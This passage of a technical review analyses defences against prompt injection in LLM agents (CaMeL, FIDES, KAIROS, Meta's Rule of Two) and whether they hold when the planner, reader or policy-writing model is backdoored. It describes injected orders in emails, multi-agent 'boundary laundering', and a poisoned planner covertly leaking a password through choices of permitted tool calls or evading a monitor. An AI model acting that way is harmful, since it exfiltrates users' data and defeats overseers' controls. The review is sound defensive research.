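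Gates would probably be harder to poison than the other designs. A gate depends on labels, not words, so a secret phrase can't open it. Poisoning the gates' training data could probably only weaken the separation in general, which an ordinary test would show. But the frozen model underneath could already contain a backdoor. Training gates on one of the models that Chen and colleagues poisoned would show whether reduced attention to untrusted text is enough to disable the trigger.

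Correct labels also depend on the server's rules about what to trust. For one test with web pages, Shilov and colleagues had to separate text that visitors could edit from the site's own buttons. Their design labels everything the model writes as trusted, so if the assistant copies Bob's order into its notes, the copy loses the "untrusted" label. The original version of ASIDE avoids this by treating the model's replies as data, but on GPT-OSS-20B that policy made the model slightly worse at using tools.

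## What can be enforced outside the model, and does it hold if the model is poisoned?

Ordinary code can limit what an assistant does, and poisoned training data can't remove those limits because they aren't in the weights. Much of the protection against Bob's email therefore remains even if the model is poisoned. The main exception is when the poisoned model plans the assistant's actions and the trigger appears in the user's own request. The code then has little basis for treating the attacker's actions differently from the user's.

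### Withholding tools

The simplest form of external enforcement is to give the assistant fewer tools. An assistant that can read mail but not send it cannot forward the inbox, whatever Bob writes. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the same applies to a backdoored model. If the model runs on an isolated network, it cannot send data out, even if its weights encode malicious intent. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of a complete attack in which a dormant backdoor spread through many agents and caused destruction.

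Permissions are coarse, though, because most email assistants need to send mail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message. Reading confidential files and writing to outsiders may each be acceptable alone, but an assistant that can do both gives an attacker a way to steal the files.

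David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, while the assistant reads Bob's email, it could do only what Bob may do, so it could do nothing in the user's account.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a similar rule for whole sessions. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

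- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Bob's attack needs all three. Meta uses an assistant called Email-Bot as its own example, and suggests that it read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

### Asking a person

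Many products already ask users to approve some tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools by itself and asks the user about the others. Approval doesn't depend on the model's weights, but it works only if the user pays attention. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them without thinking.

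Tracking the influence of untrusted text can reduce how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. On AgentDojo's office tasks, an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 approvals in total when it had to ask before every consequential action. Asking only when untrusted text might have influenced the action reduced the total to 32, and also hiding that text from the planning model reduced it to 19. The study assumed that people would reject attacks and did not test whether they do.

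### Six ways to isolate untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: after an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs:

- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
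- **Plan then execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice.
- **Dual LLM:** one model plans and another, without tools, reads untrusted text. The planner refers to the results by name and never sees them.
- **Code then execute:** the planner writes a complete program, which can call tools and the reading model.
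- **Context minimisation:** the software deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose, so that it cannot influence later replies.

These designs limit what an agent can do, but most still leave an attacker some influence. Suppose a user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. An injection in the calendar cannot add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

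### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed CaMeL, which uses the code-then-execute design and also records where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes CaMeL's parts and extends them.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Alice a summary of Bob's latest email. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

1. A privileged model, the planner, sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
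2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record its source (Bob) and who may read it (Bob and the user).
3. A quarantined model without tools reads the email and returns a summary. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record its origin.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the tool call, its arguments and their tags to a policy. This is a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

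The program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this email", email)
send_email(to="Alice", body=summary)
```

Bob's order to forward the inbox may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, so it can only produce a bad summary. The program has no line that forwards the inbox, and Bob cannot add one. If the program branches on the email's content, Bob can influence only which of the planner's branches runs.

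The tags matter when untrusted text supplies an argument. If the user had asked for the summary to go to the address in Bob's email, Bob would choose the recipient. The program would run as planned, but the address would carry Bob's tag, so a policy could reject it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives altered recipients and file names as examples of what this check is meant to catch.

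### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, a Microsoft system, applies the same idea to an agent that decides one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists its permitted readers. If the agent derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ is trusted only if both $x$ and $y$ are, and its readers are those allowed to read both:

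$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

Code checks the labels before each tool call. Kolluri and colleagues, who build on FIDES, allow a tool to send data $d$ to a set of recipients $R$ if either of two conditions holds:

$$\text{the agent decided to send it in a trusted context} \quad \text{or} \quad R \subseteq R_d$$

Alice is not a permitted reader of Bob's email, so sending her the summary fails the second condition. It meets the first, because the planner had seen only the user's request when it decided to send the message.

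The FIDES planner keeps its context trusted by receiving untrusted results as named variables with hidden contents. It can inspect a variable if necessary, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential actions. It can also ask a quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether Bob is requesting a meeting. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept the yes-or-no answer, since a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection.

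### Checking effects instead of tool calls

CaMeL and FIDES check the calls that an agent makes through its declared tools. A coding agent can also write and run a script that acts without calling any of those tools. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts an unmodified agent inside a small virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it.

KAIROS can also postpone a decision. In one example, the agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so the policy has no clear basis for allowing or blocking it. KAIROS holds the change in a temporary copy while the agent keeps working. When the agent commits its code, the hook tries to send out a secret key, and the policy blocks it. A separate judge, normally a language model, reviews the record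 of this attempt and discards the hook before it reaches the user's real files.

### Security and cost on AgentDojo

The remaining figures in the table below come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, and *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), which cites the revised results for Progent. Progent enforces written rules about tool calls.

| System | Successful attacks: undefended → defended | Harmless tasks completed: undefended → defended | Reported by |
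|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL, 2026 rerun | not given → 0 of 629 | not given → 30% | *SecureClaw* |
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* |
| KAIROS | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | Hempel and colleagues |
| KAIROS, refusing all unclear cases | 47.0% → about the same as above | 82.7% → 42.7% | Hempel and colleagues |

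The FIDES task figures are unweighted averages over the benchmark's four areas of work. The experiments used different models and setups, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems.

CaMeL's 30% is far below the 77% that *ConfGuard* (2026) cites for it. The rerun used an adapted version of the released code, and implementation details can matter a lot. For example, CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any output, so it needs an exact description of the format.

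Costa and colleagues reported zero successful attacks against FIDES, but they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where the attack will come from. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues reclassified after inspecting them.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate how much defenses reduce an agent's usefulness, because they compare a defended agent working alone with an undefended one that nobody should leave unsupervised. With o3-mini and no human help, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks. FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own version, Prudentia, which tells the planner about the policies, completed 59.1%.

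The benchmark's standard attacks rarely succeed against recent models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two 2026 models on banking tasks and found that no attacks succeeded, even without a defence. A strict list of approved payees cut completion of harmless tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. These results come from only 20 test pairs. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of using fixed ones. Its attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against both CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

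### When one agent instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., October 2026) describes an attack that got past CaMeL by using several agents. In the test system, an orchestrator passed work to a database agent and a notification agent. Each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

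The first two agents correctly handled the order as untrusted data. The orchestrator's program then pasted the summary, with the order inside it, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

Their remedy is a version of CaMeL that sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate averaged over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. None of these tests used security policies, so they measured only whether untrusted text could change the plan.

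On a second benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Adding separate channels lowered completion for those two models by less than one more point.

### What if the planner is poisoned?

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the planner is trustworthy, which a developer may have no good way to check. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes attacks through poisoned examples, backdoored base models, and a compromised website that misleads the agent producing the training data.

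No published experiment appears to have tested CaMeL or FIDES with a poisoned model. The table and four cases below are therefore inferences from how the systems work, except where they cite a test. They all use the same request, to summarize Bob's email for Alice.

| Control | Poisoned reader | Poisoned planner, trigger in email | Poisoned planner, trigger in request | Poisoned policy writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
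| No access to a dangerous tool | holds | holds | holds | holds if people set the access |
| Plan reflects the user's request | holds | holds if no email text reaches the planner | fails | holds |
| Recipient must have a trusted source | holds if reader output is always untrusted | holds | fails unless code checks the user's own words | may be missing |
| Recipient must be a permitted reader | holds | holds | holds against direct copying | may be missing |
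| Message is accurate | fails | depends on the reader | fails | never covered |

### A poisoned reader

Poisoning the quarantined reader changes little, because CaMeL is designed to tolerate a reader that follows injected instructions. A trigger in Bob's email might make the reader follow his instructions every time instead of occasionally. But the reader still has no tools, the program still sends one message to Alice, and any address the reader takes from the email still carries Bob's tag.

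The code doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. Alice may receive a false account of the email or a phishing link from a colleague she trusts. A rule about sources can't detect this, because the summary is supposed to come from Bob's email. Costa and colleagues reclassified AgentDojo's results without counting attacks that only changed text, and Hempel and colleagues also exclude harm from the agent's reply alone. Code can do more where it can check a value independently. *ConfGuard*, which protects agents that maintain machinery, rejects values that don't fit a physical model of the machine, but no comparable check exists for the meaning of an email.

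Poisoning also exposes a weakness in how FIDES labels the reader's answers. FIDES gives each answer the combined label of the reader's inputs. If a poisoned reader had only trusted inputs but produced an attacker's address memorised during training, FIDES would label that address as trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this by putting everything the reader writes in their least trusted category, whatever it has read.

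### A poisoned planner with the trigger in the email

CaMeL's planner finishes writing its program before the interpreter fetches Bob's email, so a trigger in the email never reaches the planner. The planner therefore acts as a clean model would, however strong the backdoor is. Hierarchy training gave no such protection against the secret phrase in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

This guarantee holds only if no planner sees the email's contents. Boundary laundering would carry the trigger to a second agent's planner. In FIDES, the planner might inspect the email, which would activate the planner's backdoor. The code would still block most consequential actions because the context would now be untrusted, but the planner could send data to anyone already allowed to read it.

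Prudentia adds another route by letting the user endorse text as trusted. This is convenient when an email lists ten jobs, since one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who sees a harmless email with a slightly odd phrase has no reason to refuse, and endorsing it would give the trigger full authority.

Short answers may be less safe with a poisoned model than with a clean one. An ordinary injection has to fit an instruction into the answer, but a backdoored planner already has the instruction in its weights and needs only a trigger. A "yes" would be a poor trigger because it is so common, but a rare choice from a long list could work. Bob's email address could also work if the system shows verified addresses to the planner as trusted data. Verification proves that Bob controls the address, but he may have chosen its characters to match the trigger.

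### A poisoned planner with the trigger in the user's request

This is the most damaging of the three cases in which a poisoned model reads or plans. The planner's trigger could be something users might type themselves, like Hu and colleagues' file paths. Once triggered, the planner could write a program that sends the whole inbox to an address memorised from its training data. The interpreter would then stop Bob's email from interfering with that program, even though it isn't the program the user wanted.

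Labels don't reveal a backdoor, because they record which text influenced a decision and a backdoor acts through the model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues treat constants in the program as trusted, which would include an attacker's address that a poisoned model wrote there. The FIDES planner has received only the user's request, so it decides in a trusted context and meets the first of the two conditions for sending data.

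A stricter policy could require both conditions, which would block mail to the attacker, who is not a permitted reader of the inbox. But it would also hold the summary for Alice until the user approved it. A more convenient check would use code instead of the model to compare each recipient with the names in the user's actual message. This would let the summary through and block mail to a stranger, but a poisoned planner could still delete files or send Alice something false.

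*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this case. It simulated a compromised model, rather than poisoning one, by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call. The defence is code that records what the agent has done in the session and forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending a message outside.

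On AgentDojo, this cut successful data theft from 75–100% to 0% in all four areas of work. Other kinds of harm are harder to define as forbidden combinations. Adding a statement of the task, made before the session started, reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The task completion rate fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. The tests used the benchmark's fixed attacks, and a poisoned planner could choose harmful actions that fit the stated task.

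A poisoned planner could also leak data without copying it. FIDES's secrecy guarantee covers direct flows of data, not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. A clean planner may leak a little this way by accident. A poisoned one could encode each bit of a password by choosing between two permitted, publicly visible calls, so a password of eight seven-bit characters would take 56 calls. A limit on the number of calls would slow the leak. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network packets.

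Hempel and colleagues assume that the whole agent may be hostile, and some of KAIROS's guarantees hold even then. Every effect goes through the monitor, none becomes permanent before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside sees an effect that the monitor refuses. But the monitor can still make the wrong decision. It traces data by watching what enters and leaves the virtual machine, so an agent that deliberately encodes a secret can hide where it came from. CaMeL has an advantage here because its interpreter carries out each operation and can keep the data tagged with its source.

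### A poisoned model that writes the policies

Writing policies by hand is slow, so developers have an incentive to let a model draft them. CaMeLoT can extract rules from a user's request and translate them into temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "no one may isolate a computer until an incident team approves". A program then checks the plan against the rules before any tool runs.

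If the model that writes the rules is poisoned, the enforcement program still enforces them exactly, including those that are too loose. CaMeLoT rejects a drafted rule that is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist, but these checks can't detect that a necessary rule is missing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning, but its guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. The same limit applies to honest mistakes in policies that people write. A poisoned rule-writing model could do more damage than a poisoned planner if a company reuses the policies it writes, because one loose rule would then affect every session.

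The order in which a system combines rules can contain the damage. Muruaga lets each new layer narrow the permissions of the one above but never widen them. For permitted actions $A$ and forbidden combinations $X$:

$$A = A_1 \cap A_2, \qquad X = X_1 \cup X_2$$

If people write the first layer of policy and a model writes the second, the model cannot permit anything the people forbade. At worst, its policy adds no protection or blocks useful work. Tests that attempt known forbidden actions would catch some loose rules, but probably not one that the model writes only when it sees a trigger.

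### Tasks that untrusted text has to steer

Some requests can't have a fixed plan. If the user says "do whatever Bob asks in his last email", the planner must know what Bob asks before it can plan. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo implies that about 20 of its 97 tasks depend on data in this way. Most of them are in banking and Slack, and they include following the instructions in a bill or a file.

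Yes-or-no questions and fixed lists of options let a planner do more without reading the text, but the developer has to foresee the options. A user can also endorse the email or approve each action. Otherwise, a person or system has to judge whether an action fits what the user meant.

The best argument for learned defences is that a user's intent can rarely be fully specified in advance, as Hempel and colleagues write. In their tests, KAIROS completed 42.7% of harmless tasks when it refused everything its written policy didn't cover. Letting a language model judge the unclear cases raised this to 85.1%, with no measurable loss of security. The security result held when an attacker rewrote the injections to target KAIROS, but the judge was not a poisoned model.

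Meta prefers ordinary software limits and human approval for now. It says some popular uses will fit its rule badly, such as background tasks where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. For these, it plans more research on having other models supervise. Meta intends the rule to last only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more doubtful that this will ever happen and prioritises limits enforced by code. He still recommends marking untrusted text, because it makes attacks harder. His advice to log failed tool calls relies on attackers needing several attempts to refine an injection. A backdoor might work the first time, so the logs could give less warning.

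Learned defences are also the main protection for the summary Alice receives, because code can check almost nothing in it. Hierarchy training and role probes can both help, but poisoning can undo the training, and nobody knows how well the probes would work on a poisoned model.

A learned judge is also vulnerable, since it reads untrusted text and could have its own backdoor. KAIROS limits the damage by letting the judge decide only the cases that the written policy leaves open. If the judge and the agent are the same model, one trigger could affect both, which is a good reason to use a judge trained on different data.
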